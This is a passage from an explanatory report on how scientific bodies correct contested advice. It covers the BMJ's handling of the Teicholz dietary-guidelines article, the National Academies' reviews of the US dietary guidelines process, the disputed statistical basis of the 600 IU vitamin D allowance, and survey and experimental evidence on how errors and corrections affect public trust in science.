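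The journal published its decision on 2 December 2016, almost 13 months after CSPI's letter. Retraction Watch's *BMJ won't retract controversial dietary guidelines article; issues lengthy correction* (2016) reprints the notice. The editors quoted the article's wrong statements, called them "incorrect", and pointed to the parts of the committee's report that described its search strategy and its rules for including studies. They added that the committee had used some non-systematic approaches. In a separate clarification, they acknowledged that the committee had considered most of the older trials that Teicholz said it had overlooked, because two reviews it used had covered them. But they found "no grounds" for retraction, and the editor in chief, Fiona Godlee, stood by the article.

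Both sides claimed vindication. Teicholz argued in *Comment on BMJ Correction Notice* that the corrections did not materially undermine any of the article's key claims. Bonnie Liebman of CSPI counted seven of the 11 alleged errors as corrected or clarified and called it startling that the journal still endorsed the conclusions. Liebman had the stronger argument, because the correction withdrew the article's main factual charge. But not retracting the article was also defensible, since journals mostly reserve retraction for fraud or unreliable findings. Teicholz was right that the committee's methods had weaknesses, though she described them incorrectly.

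The notice was a more useful correction than anything the public received about cholesterol, because readers could see each wrong sentence and look up the right information. The BMJ also brought in named outsiders at the start, whereas the IPCC's protocol uses fully independent experts only as a last resort. The journal handled the waiting period less well. According to CSPI's *BMJ Stains Its Reputation by Not Retracting Teicholz Article*, the editor promised CSPI a result by the end of June 2016, but Teicholz later revealed that the journal had told her in April that her article would stand.

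### What the National Academies recommended

While the BMJ was considering the complaint, Congress ordered a review of how the departments produce the guidelines. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, appointed 14 experts to conduct it. Like the InterAcademy Council's committee on the IPCC, they examined the process and did not judge whether the advice was right.

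In February 2017 the National Academies published a report on how the departments choose the advisory committee, and that September they published one on the rest of the process. The first, *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), found the selection thoughtful but too secretive. Officials narrowed 150 to 200 candidates to a shortlist by a largely subjective process. Candidates disclosed their financial interests to ethics officers on a confidential form, but had no formal way to declare other interests, such as unpaid advisory roles or strong public positions. The report recommended that a neutral third party draw up the shortlist, and that the public see the provisional members and their known conflicts before the appointments became final. The experts admitted they had no evidence that a third party would choose different people, but expected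 it to improve public confidence.

The second report, the National Academies' *Redesigning the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), was more critical. It acknowledged that the process had become more evidence-based over 30 years, but concluded that the integrity of the guidelines was "compromised". It found the basic steps for each type of analysis reasonable, but the methods not rigorous enough to meet current standards. Advisory committee members and government staff shared the work of systematic reviews without a clear division of responsibility, and some reviews fell behind new research because topics were reviewed so infrequently. The departments had also not clearly explained why the final guidelines differed from the committee's conclusions, as in the cholesterol passage.

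Congress later asked how far the departments had acted on this advice. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Process to Develop the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2020-2025* (2023) goes through the second report's seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What the departments did for the 2020–2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Divide the advisory committee's work among three groups, one of them working continuously | Did not create the groups, but enlarged the committee and moved some of its tasks |
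| Explain any departure from the committee's conclusions | Mostly done: explained the differences on alcohol and added sugars, but set no criteria for when to explain |
| Separate the roles of staff and committee, and get outside peer review of systematic reviews | Partly done: introduced peer review, but only by federal scientists |
| Bring systematic reviews up to best practice | Mostly done |
| Improve the modelling of eating patterns | Made some refinements but kept the same methods |
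| Standardise how to identify "nutrients of concern" | Almost fully done |
| Use methods that treat diet as a complex system | Not done: received money for a workshop in 2022 |

The departments found it easier to improve their own technical work than to share control with outsiders. They argued that their existing arrangements met the goals and that new groups would be costly. The evaluators accepted that the obstacles were real, and that the 2017 advice had arrived about a year and a half into the cycle. But they thought the departments could easily have used reviewers from outside the federal government. The evaluators couldn't tell whether following the advice fully would have changed what the guidelines recommended.

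Disclosure also remained incomplete. CSPI (2023) complained that the departments had asked candidates for the 2025 committee about their funding and affiliations but had not published the answers.

### The guidelines of January 2026

The 2025 advisory committee delivered its report in December 2024, shortly before a change of administration. On 7 January 2026 the departments published guidelines that departed from this report much further than the 2016 edition had from its committee's. The administration "put aside" the committee's report, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Updated 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026). CSPI calculated that the departments had rejected more than half of the committee's recommendations. Cristina Palacios, a member of the committee, complained in *New US dietary guidelines recommend more protein and whole milk* that the government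 had ignored most of its advice.

The new edition encourages people to eat more protein and fat and fewer highly processed foods. It has 10 pages, down from 164 in the previous edition, according to Close Concerns' *The US Department of Agriculture publishes a new dietary guideline for 2025-2030*. The departments took their evidence from a separate 90-page document, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which has an appendix of more than 400 pages. Nestle explains that the departments had appointed another group to redo the advisory committee's work. According to FoodPrint, a website about food production, this group listed what it saw as flaws in the committee's process and presented its own evidence.

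One stated objection was that the committee had used a "health equity lens", which meant considering how race, culture and income affect people's diets. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* reports that the administration called this a "primary concern" and used it to justify dismissing the recommendations. The Stanford commentary replies that these factors are essential to public health advice. Even if the objection was fair, the new group still had to identify studies that the committee had missed or misread to show that any particular finding about food was wrong.

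National associations of doctors, heart specialists and diabetes specialists raised concerns about the advice on salt, red meat and whole-fat dairy products. Other critics focused on procedure. The Nutrition Policy Institute (2026) contrasted the new edition with the usual process, in which a committee spends about two years compiling a scientific report and the public can comment. The 2025 committee had also been criticized. According to FoodPrint, some critics thought it had missed an opportunity to give clear advice on ultra-processed foods, and a few suspected industry influence. The departments kept some of the committee's recommendations.

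The law allowed all of this because the committee's role is only advisory. The departments followed the National Academies' advice to explain their departures from the committee's report, and did so at far greater length than they had explained the cholesterol change. The weakness was that the departments chose the people who criticised the report and then wrote the guidelines themselves. Nobody independent of them decided which alleged flaws were errors, which were differences of opinion and which were objections to the committee's values. If a later government restores the old advice by the same method, readers will be no better able to tell whether the science has changed.

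### How Britain reopens old advice

Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition reviews one subject at a time instead of issuing a new edition of its advice every five years. It takes up a subject when the health departments ask it to or when its members see enough new evidence, and it publishes a draft for comment. It often starts from a specific recommendation made by the committee it replaced. Its 2015 report on carbohydrates halved the recommended maximum for free sugars (those that manufacturers, cooks or consumers add to food, plus the sugars in honey and fruit juice) from 10% of energy to 5%. Its 2019 report on saturated fat reviewed the 1994 limit of about 10% of energy and kept it.

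This usually explains the advice better than the American cycle does, because a whole report deals with whether one piece of advice still holds. When a committee examines a limit and confirms it, the public also learns that the limit was checked, which would not be clear from a new edition that didn't discuss it. The disadvantage is delay, since 25 years passed between the two judgements on saturated fat. In 2017, the National Academies' experts recommended a similar system for the United States, in which a permanent group would watch for new evidence and only the subjects that needed a full review would get one. The departments had not created that group when the 2025 committee began its work.

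Both countries' methods are designed for evidence that accumulates over time. They are poorly suited to miscalculations, because correcting one requires no new evidence about diet. Researchers believe they have found such an error in the North American recommendation for vitamin D.

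## A disputed calculation in the vitamin D recommendation

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, recommended that people in the United States and Canada aged 1 to 70 get 600 international units (IU) of vitamin D a day, and older people 800. Three years later two researchers in Alberta argued that the committee had misread its own graph, and that the true figure might be nearly 15 times as high. The Academies set up two review panels and kept the original recommendation.

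### How the committee reached 600 IU

The 600 IU is a Recommended Dietary Allowance, which the Institute of Medicine's *Dietary Reference Intakes for Calcium and Vitamin D* (2011) defines as an intake likely to meet the needs of about 97.5% of healthy people. It has to be higher than the average need, because someone who ate only the average amount would have an even chance of getting too little. A committee normally estimates the average need and adds two standard deviations (a measure of how much needs vary from person to person). If needs follow a bell curve, the result covers about 97.5% of people.

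This method did not suit vitamin D. Most trials had tested a single dose, often a high one, and skin also makes vitamin D in sunlight. The committee therefore used a blood marker, 25-hydroxyvitamin D, which rises with intake. *Dietary Reference Intakes for Adequacy*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report, explains how the committee chose a target. The risk of rickets rises when the marker falls below 30 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L), and the committee found little evidence that bones benefit from levels above 50. It took 40 nmol/L as enough for half the population and 50 for 97.5%.

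The committee then had to find the intake that would produce those levels. To exclude the effect of sunlight, it used trials from northern winters and Antarctica. Ten trials, several of which tested more than one dose, supplied 32 group averages. The committee fitted a curve through these averages, with a band around it to show the uncertainty. At 600 IU a day, the curve predicted an average level of 63 nmol/L, and the lower edge of the band was at 56. The committee rounded 56 down to 50 for safety and concluded that 600 IU would be enough for 97.5% of people.

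### Why averages mislead about individuals

Veugelers and Ekwaru (2014), in *A Statistical Error in the Estimation of the Recommended Dietary Allowance*, accepted the trials and the target of 50 but objected to the last step of the calculation. The committee had built its band from study averages, so 97.5% of study averages would be above the lower edge, but it had read that edge as the level that 97.5% of people would exceed.

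An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that everyone in a country takes the same dose, and that their blood levels average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. About 97.5% of them will be above 30 (60 minus twice 15), and about a quarter will be below 50. Now suppose that 32 research teams each measure 100 of these people and publish only the average. Averages vary less than individual levels because high and low readings cancel out. Their standard deviation is 15 divided by the square root of 100, or 1.5, so about 97.5% of them will be above 57. Anyone who mistook these averages for individual levels would conclude that the dose keeps almost everybody above 50. If each team measured 10,000 people, nearly all the averages would be above 59.7, but a quarter of the population would still be below 50.

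Real trials also differ in their participants and laboratories, so the committee's band was wider than the one in this example, but it was still a band for averages.

Veugelers and Ekwaru redid the calculation. Eight of the ten trials had published standard deviations as well as averages, for 23 doses. For each dose, they subtracted two standard deviations from the average to get the level that about 97.5% of participants exceeded, then fitted a line through the 23 results. The line was at 26.8 nmol/L for 600 IU and did not reach 50 nmol/L until 8,895 IU. They also cited two Canadian studies in which 10% and 15% of people who took supplements had levels below 50 nmol/L, and argued that the share should have been no more than 2.5% if the allowance were adequate.

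Kevin Cashman, a nutrition scientist at University College Cork, had made much the same criticism soon after the 2011 report. Cashman (2018), in *Vitamin D Requirements for the Future*, describes the band a little differently, as showing with 95% certainty that half of the people taking the dose will be above the target. The band is too narrow for individuals under either description.

The committee could have avoided the problem. Most of the trials had published the spread among their participants, and in the same chapter the committee had based its calcium allowance for younger adults on a prediction interval, the wider kind of band. If its reading of the vitamin D graph was a mistake, it was an error from the start rather than a statement that became outdated.

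### How much would 97.5% of people need?

Other researchers soon published their own estimates. Heaney, Garland and colleagues (*Letter to Veugelers, P.J. and Ekwaru, J.P*, 2015) used a database run by GrassrootsHealth, a group that recommends blood levels twice as high as the committee's target. Veugelers, Pham and Ekwaru (*Optimal Vitamin D Supplementation Doses*, 2015) returned to the question with far more data. Cashman's team obtained the individual records from seven winter trials. Cashman also reports an estimate by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

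| Estimate | Evidence | Daily intake to bring 97.5% of people to 50 nmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Veugelers and Ekwaru, 2014 | 23 doses from the committee's own trials | 8,895 IU |
| Heaney and colleagues, 2015 | 3,657 people | About 7,000 IU, of which 3,875 from supplements |
| Veugelers and colleagues, 2015 | 108 published estimates | 2,909 IU |
| Veugelers and colleagues, 2015 | 13,987 observations of people in a health programme | 3,094 IU (normal weight), 4,450 (overweight), 7,248 (obese) |
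| Cashman, 2018 | Individual records of about 880 people | 1,152 IU |
| EFSA, 2016 | Group averages, plus the spread of blood levels in five population studies | 644 IU |

The highest figure, 8,895 IU a day, is the least reliable. According to Heaney and colleagues, nobody in the committee's trials took more than 2,400 IU a day, so Veugelers and Ekwaru had to extend their line to almost four times the largest dose tested. The line rises by only 23 nmol/L between 600 and 8,895 IU, so a small change in its slope moves the estimate by thousands of units. If it had risen twice as fast, it would have reached 50 nmol/L at about 4,750 IU. Veugelers and Ekwaru warned readers to be cautious about the number, and they cut it by two thirds in their second paper.

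Heaney and colleagues presented their result as confirmation, but it includes vitamin D from sun, and the committee's allowance is for people who get almost no sun. People in their database who took no supplements already averaged 85 nmol/L, well above the 63 that the committee predicted for people taking 600 IU in winter. The letter counted this level as more than 3,000 IU a day from food and sun and added that to the supplements. Robert Heaney had already argued, in *Vitamin D and Bone Health* (2011), that both the allowance and the blood target were too low.

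Cashman's comparison is the most useful because it applied both methods to the same trials. The committee's method, which used averages, gave 632 IU, while the individual records gave 1,152 IU. If the allowance was meant to bring 97.5% of people to 50 nmol/L, using averages made it a little over half as large as it should have been. That is a substantial fault, but it does not explain a figure of 7,000 or 9,000 IU.

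Changing the laboratory method can instead lower the estimated allowance. In an Endocrine Society press release (2017), J. Christopher Gallagher, a member of the 2011 committee, reported that remeasuring vitamin D with better technology had reduced the estimate from 800 IU to 400 IU.

### Why experts who accept the criticism still reject high doses

After the 2011 report, the Institute of Medicine issued an announcement explaining how the committee had set the allowance. According to Cashman, the Institute said that the allowance should meet the needs of 97.5% of people, but that nobody should aim to get 97.5% of people above a blood level of 50 nmol/L. These statements are consistent because the committee had chosen 50 as the level that would satisfy people with unusually high needs. Half the population needs no more than 40, so someone at 45 may be getting enough.

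The published figures allow a rough test of this defence. If the average level at 600 IU is 63 and 97.5% of people are above 26.8, the standard deviation is about 18, and nearly a quarter of people would be below 50. The committee's two targets imply that needs average 40 with a standard deviation of 5. If people's needs are unrelated to how strongly their blood levels respond to the vitamin, about 11% would be below their own need. The defence therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent shortfall, but 11% is still more than four times the share the definition allows. This estimate applies only to people who get almost no sun, and it uses the spread that Veugelers and Ekwaru found.

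Taylor, Sempos and colleagues (2017), in *Vitamin D*, defended the 2011 values on broader grounds. They noted that expert panels in Britain and the European Union had independently arrived at comparable or slightly lower intakes. Two of the four co-authors had helped to produce the American values, Patsy Brannon as a committee member and Christine Taylor as the leader of the committee's staff.

The agreement between panels is weaker support than it looks. EFSA also worked mainly from group averages. The Nordic countries used the committee's method with the same target and arrived at 400 IU. Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition used individual data, which is the better statistical approach, but it could still recommend less because it aimed for a blood level of only 25 nmol/L.

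Safety is a stronger reason for caution. The committee set an upper limit of 4,000 IU a day for adults and saw possible reason for concern if blood levels stayed above 125 nmol/L. People respond differently to the same dose, so a dose large enough for the weakest responders raises blood levels much higher in the strongest. Cashman calculated that the top 2.5% of people would reach 110 nmol/L at 1,152 IU and 125 nmol/L at about 1,520 IU. By those figures, recommending 2,909 IU for everybody would put more than 2.5% of people above 125 nmol/L.

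Taylor and colleagues added examples of supplements with disappointing results. Many people recommended beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, until clinical trials found unexpected harm. In a 2016 trial, people over 70 took high monthly doses of vitamin D to prevent falls, but falls appeared to increase. A review of 18 trials with 50,623 participants found cancer in 7.6% of those who took vitamin D and 7.7% of those who did not. These examples show why a committee would want evidence of benefit before raising an allowance to fix a statistical mistake. They don't show that 1,152 IU a day is harmful, and the trial on falls tested large monthly doses instead of small daily ones.

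Heaney and colleagues anticipated the safety objection. They pointed out that skin makes far more than 7,000 IU in summer sun, and that the average blood level at their supplement dose would stay below 125 nmol/L. But they said only that the upper end of the range would be below 250 nmol/L, which would allow many people to exceed the level that worried the committee.

### What the Academies did

The 2011 committee disbanded when it finished its report, so critics could not send it a claim of error. Veugelers and Ekwaru made their case in a journal and asked for the allowance to be reconsidered. Nothing in the dispute suggests there was a standing procedure like the IPCC's.

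The Academies nevertheless responded with a two-phase review of whether there were errors and what effect they had. A note on the catalogue page for the Institute of Medicine report now explains that the review followed "claims of methodological errors", and the page links to both panels' reports. This was better than the IPCC's error protocol in two respects, because independent panels judged the claim from the start and the Academies published the panels' reports.

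According to Cashman, the Academies clarified that the committee had deliberately chosen intakes that should overshoot the target levels, rather than using a prediction interval for individuals. For example, the committee expected its average requirement of 400 IU to produce a level of 59 when the target was 40. But in Cashman's view, a margin of this kind falls far short of covering the 97.5th percentile.

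The National Academies did not issue an erratum with a new number. The note on the catalogue page omits the panels' verdict, so readers have to open the two reports to learn whether the panels found an error. The Academies' project page lists the study as completed and does not mention the review. The free copy of the disputed chapter on a US government website has no warning at the start. In effect, the Academies judged the complaint and published their judgement, but not where most readers of the number would see it.

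### Still open in 2026

Both sides can still claim to be right. In October, Martin (2026) told American family doctors in *Vitamin D Supplementation in Community-Dwelling Adults* that people should consume 600 IU a day up to the age of 70 and 800 IU after that. Six weeks later, Grant (2026) reported in *Re-Evaluating Vitamin D Guidelines* the view of a panel of critics that current recommendations "rely on flawed statistical assumptions". A doctor who read both might not learn that the Academies had investigated the question years earlier.

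Critics have also given their own accounts of the outcome, and one goes further than Cashman's. *It Is Time for HHS to Update Its Vitamin D Policies*, a post on the advocacy blog Popular Rationalism, states that the Academies "acknowledged the calculation error in 2017" and left the recommendations unchanged. In Cashman's account, the Academies explained what the committee had done and did not call it a mistake.

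A 2024 review, *Integrating Endocrine, Genomic, and Extra-Skeletal Benefits of Vitamin D*, calls the allowance invalid but misdescribes the committee's calculation. It credits the committee with subtracting two standard deviations from each average, a step the committee had left out and Veugelers and Ekwaru had supplied.

The scientific argument has meanwhile moved from the statistics to which blood level people should aim for. In 2011 the Endocrine Society, which represents hormone specialists, recommended 75 nmol/L. *Vitamin D Supplements* (Tufts Now, 2024) reports that the society's 2024 guidelines set no target because the evidence is insufficient, and give no specific doses even for the groups they advise to take more vitamin D. If nobody knows which level to aim for, a more accurate way of reaching 50 nmol/L matters less than either side assumed in 2014.

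To close the dispute, a procedure would have had to separate three questions that the two sides keep confusing. The first is whether a band fitted to averages describes individuals, and it does not. The second is whether the allowance should bring 97.5% of people to 50 nmol/L or only to their own need, a matter of definition that the Academies could settle in a sentence. The third is how many units to recommend, which depends on the first two answers and on new data. Even a notice like the IPCC's Contested Erratum would have put the disputed claim on a public list of corrections.

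Only a new committee can now change the number, and the American and Canadian governments would have to ask for one. The last committee worked for about two years. It replaced values set in 1997, and its own values have now been in place a year longer than the 1997 ones were.

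## What errors and corrections did to public trust

Scientists and panels have an obvious reason to keep corrections quiet, because they fear that admitting a mistake will cost them public trust. Whether it does depends on three effects that people often run together:

- the error: people learn that a report contained a false statement
- the handling: the panel delays, denies the problem or insults the person who raised it
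- the correction: the panel admits the mistake and perhaps changes how it works

In the glacier case, all three reached the public within days, often in the same news story. Researchers can separate them in experiments, but the participants judge invented scientists rather than a panel they have heard of.

### The leaked e-mails and the polls

The glacier story broke a few weeks after a bigger scandal, which critics and some journalists called "climategate". In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in England, and more than a thousand e-mails and other documents appeared online. Critics alleged that scientists had exaggerated warming, suppressed research they disagreed with and conspired to delete messages that the public had a right to request. In the best-known exchange, Phil Jones, the unit's director, told the American climate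 scientist Michael Mann about a "trick" concerning a decline in some tree-ring records. Both men said that critics had taken the words out of context, and inquiries later cleared them.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares two national surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in October and November 2008 and one of 1,001 people around New Year 2010. It also gives some results from May 2011.

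| American adults who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought humans were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists on the subject | About 83% | 74% | 76% |

By May 2011, belief in global warming had recovered half of its decline. Trust in scientists had regained only two of the nine points it had lost, a change within the surveys' margin of error. But that trust had started high, and even at its lowest, far more Americans trusted scientists than trusted television weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) or the mainstream news media (36%).

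The e-mails could not have affected most people directly, because only 29% of respondents in the second survey had heard of them. About a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% said they trusted them more. About 13% of all adults therefore reported losing trust.

The loss was concentrated among people already inclined to doubt climate science. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. The best single predictor of lost trust was what Leiserowitz and colleagues call individualism, a worldview that goes with opposition to government action on climate. Worldview, politics and demographic traits together explained 57% of the differences in reported loss of trust, while age, sex, income, education and race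 alone explained about 1%.

These answers have a weakness, because the surveyors asked people to report how a story had changed their minds. A conservative who had never trusted climate scientists could sincerely dislike the e-mails and tell the interviewer that they had lowered his trust. The 13% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit.

The timing also points to other causes. Gallup and Pew had recorded falling belief in global warming earlier in 2009, before the e-mails became public. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to 10%, and another study found that environmental concern fell most in counties with high unemployment. Newspaper coverage of global warming had shrunk to about a third of its 2007 peak. The second survey also took place after an unusually cold and snowy December, though cold weather cannot explain declines that began in the spring.

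Two polls from 2009 give some evidence of a sudden drop in trust. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention that different organisations, polling two weeks apart, asked an identical question about trust in what scientists say about the environment, and the second result was 11 points lower. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who studies American opinion on climate, thought it "very unlikely" that public regard for climate scientists had fallen sharply since his own 2009 survey, and said scientists were overreacting, according to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that ClimateGate has had limited impact*. He based this judgement on 30 years of watching how slowly such opinions move, not on a new poll.

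The most defensible reading is that the e-mails deepened a decline that was already under way, mainly among conservatives.

### Why nobody can isolate the glacier error

The second American survey ended about two weeks before the *Sunday Times* story about the 2035 date, so the glacier error can explain very little of the drops the survey recorded. Between New Year 2010 and May 2011, Americans heard about the error, the accusations that followed it and two outside reviews. Trust in scientists was 74% before these events and 76% after them. A recovery from the e-mails could have hidden a small loss of trust from the glacier story, but a large and lasting loss is hard to reconcile with those figures.

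A Populus poll for the BBC in early February 2010 found that 75% of British adults thought climate change was a reality, down from 83% in November. The e-mails, the failure of the Copenhagen summit, a very cold winter and the glacier admission all came between the two polls, so the polls cannot show how much, if at all, each contributed to the eight-point drop.

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches for "global warming hoax" as a sign of scepticism. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that these searches were more common in the year before the two controversies than in the year after. Searches for "climategate" fell by half every six days. Goldsmith told the University of Oxford that the pattern suggested "no long-term change" in scepticism.

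This is the only one of these data sources that shows the two stories separately. *What Google searches (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (Hope, 2014), a report for the website Carbon Brief, describes the glacier spike as small and the effect of the e-mails as notably stronger. That ranking seems plausible, because the e-mails led to accusations of dishonesty against named people, whereas the glacier passage was a careless mistake in a long report.

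Search data cannot measure trust, however, and Goldsmith warned against reading motives into it. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal. When Hope searched for "climategate", a website that answers sceptics' arguments was the fifth result. A person can also lose trust without searching for anything.

DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reports a reply to the search study. The reply found that sceptical blogs wrote more and more about the e-mails long after other people had lost interest. That fits the survey results. Most of the public forgot the affair, and a committed minority continued to treat it as evidence.

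### Scientists who admit mistakes

The polls recorded reactions to everything at once, but in experiments researchers can hold the error constant and change only what the scientist does about it.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, then rated X's ability, X's ethics and how likely the result was to be true. They rated all three again after each of eight possible sequels. The table shows how the ratings changed after four of these, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

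| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed to confirm the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, failed to confirm the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X did nothing further and moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

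Participants who read that a researcher, X, had published a failure to confirm X's own result believed the original result less but thought better of X. When another researcher failed to confirm the result, X's reputation fell slightly to moderately, and it fell further if X criticised the new study. If X agreed that the original might be wrong, or investigated why the two results differed, X's reputation rose above its starting level. Active psychology researchers (313) and undergraduates (428) gave similar answers.

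The worst-rated course of action, moving on to other questions, is closest to how many panels operate. They publish a report, disband and leave the text unexamined, although their members might reasonably object that nobody asked them to stay.

There are reasons to discount the numbers. Participants knew nothing about X's field, politics or record, and each person rated all eight sequels, which encouraged them to notice the contrast. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that real cases are messier, for instance when a scientist has grounds to suspect the critics' motives. Pachauri thought he had such grounds in November 2009.

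*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested a similar idea in Germany with a design that shows where the benefit comes from. In the first study, 337 people read an invented interview with a psychologist. Depending on the version, he either doubted one of his earlier findings or said it had no weaknesses. He also said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms then under discussion in his field, such as publishing data.

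Doubting the old finding made the researcher seem slightly more honest and well-meaning, but it did not change how people rated his expertise or the credibility of his future work. His doubt accounted for about 3% of the variation in honesty ratings, once the effect of promising reform was set aside. The promise of reform accounted for 36% of that variation and 32% of the variation in credibility ratings. It made no difference whether he promised some reforms or many.

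That study had no neutral version, so the gap could mean that self-criticism helps or that denial hurts. A second study, with 365 people, added one. Some readers saw a researcher call his findings preliminary, some saw him call them definite, and some saw neither remark. The scale ran from 1 to 6.

| Rating | "Definite" | No remark | "Preliminary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
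| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Credibility of future work | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The differences between the second and third columns are too small to be statistically reliable. Readers rated the researcher lower when he insisted he was right, but barely higher when he doubted himself. By contrast, a researcher who promised reforms scored 4.98 for honesty and goodwill, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused.

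Those results suggest that a panel's first priority should be to avoid denial, and its second to change a procedure and tell people about it. An expression of regret on its own may do little. But the evidence comes from a narrow group. In the second study, 81% of participants were women and 90% had studied at university. In the first study, the researchers excluded 184 of the 521 participants, 105 of them for misunderstanding what Dr. Romberg had said, so the remaining readers were more attentive than most newspaper readers.

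### Institutions that change their advice

Studies of official projections and dietary advice are less reassuring. Kreps and Kriner's *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists had to publish projections quickly from little data and some were bound to be overturned. Playing down the uncertainty raised short-term support for policies based on the science, but later reversals of the projections could shrink that gain and even reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty from the start also reduced trust in some contexts.

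Experts usually reverse a projection because it is outdated, not because they made an avoidable error, but the public may not care about the difference. Unless somebody explains why, a person who hears one number in March and another in May knows only that the experts changed their minds.

Nutrition has a longer record of such changes. Nagler's *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages* (2013) used an American survey on topics such as wine, fish and coffee. People who had seen more conflicting information were more confused about what to eat and more likely to think that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. According to the Australian medical magazine InSight+ (2014), the sample was 631 people, 72% of whom had medium or high exposure. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*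 describes similar links in Britain, particularly for television. People there who felt more "backlash", meaning resentment of nutrition advice and research, tended to eat less fruit and vegetables.

Surveys like these cannot show whether contradictory news causes confusion, since confused people may notice contradictions more. Clark, Nagler and Niederdeppe therefore ran an experiment with 901 American adults, reported in *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure*. Those who read contradictory news about carbohydrates and fats became more confused and more resentful than people who read uncontested health advice on other subjects or read nothing.

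There is good evidence that conflicting health news causes immediate confusion, but weaker evidence that it makes people reject health advice more widely. According to the University of Minnesota, Nagler's team found that people who had seen conflicting health news became less receptive to advice that nobody disputes, such as eating vegetables and exercising. Jesch's doctoral thesis, *Cascade of confusion* (2023), found support for this spillover in observational studies but not consistently in experiments, where the researcher controls what people see.

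None of these studies is about a committee withdrawing its own advice. Most contradictions in food news come from journalists reporting single studies, and readers rarely learn why the findings differ. The closest official parallel is the change on cholesterol, for which the committee and the departments gave conflicting reasons. If the harm comes from the lack of explanation, explaining a correction should reduce it. *Sustaining positive perceptions of science*, a 2022 experiment with 1,604 American adults, provides modest evidence for this. Before showing people conflicting health information, the researchers gave some of them one of three messages about how scientific discovery works. Each message encouraged a more favourable view of science.

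### Why the results conflict

Differences in whose reputation people were judging explain much of the disagreement. In five experiments published in 2025, a total of 2,420 American participants read an invented news story in which outside researchers could not reproduce a professor's finding. Depending on the version, the professor admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or gave no comment. Participants who read the admission trusted the professor more than the others did, but their trust in science, psychology or medicine as a whole hardly differed. In the last experiment, support for public funding of science was slightly lower after an admission than when reporters had not contacted the professor, though no such drop appeared in two earlier experiments.

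A panel is hard to classify because it speaks as an institution but consists of people whom readers could in principle judge as individuals. The IPCC's statement of regret carried its leaders' names, not those of the people who wrote the passage. Readers had no particular scientist to credit with honesty, so the panel may not have benefited as individuals do when they admit error. Nobody has tested this with a real panel.

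Announcing reforms may also work differently for an institution. Altenmüller and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after learning of its proposed reforms. One explanation they discuss is that participants were surprised the proposed practices were not already normal. A panel that promises to check its sources from now on risks the same reaction. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, written by a philosopher of science, argues more broadly that some forms of openness reduce trust.

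The type of mistake matters as well. Even a careful scientist can fail to reproduce a result. In another study that Altenmüller and colleagues discuss, a science blogger admitted to overgeneralising a finding, and readers thought the blogger more honest but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suspect that readers saw the overgeneralisation as carelessness that could recur, whereas Dr. Romberg's doubts suggested that he had learned something. By that reasoning, the glacier passage, which no one had checked against its source, should have somewhat damaged the IPCC's reputation for competence, however gracefully it admitted the error.

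The experiments have also tested only simple responses, in which a fictional scientist quickly admits the problem or refuses to. The IPCC did both. Its chair mocked the challenge in November, and its leaders conceded in January. An admission that comes only after pressure from the press may look like defeat instead of honesty. In Ebersole's study, X gained from agreeing with an outside critic, so an admission can help even when someone else prompts it, but X had not mocked the critic first.

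Finally, reactions to errors depend on the audience. Ebersole's participants had no political stake in Researcher X, whereas Americans who followed the leaked e-mails had a stake in that dispute, and their reactions split by ideology. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism of scientific projections by Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism by Republicans, perhaps because people did not expect it from Democrats. In New Hampshire, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust in science agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew from 10 to 64 points between March and July 2020, as President Trump turned against the CDC. A correction by the agency could not plausibly have moved opinion that far.

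General trust in science can also shift sharply for reasons largely unrelated to any one report. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes a British survey in which 84% had at least some trust in science, but the share who trusted it "a lot" had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%. When trust changes that much, surveys taken before and after an erratum would be unlikely to detect the erratum's effect.

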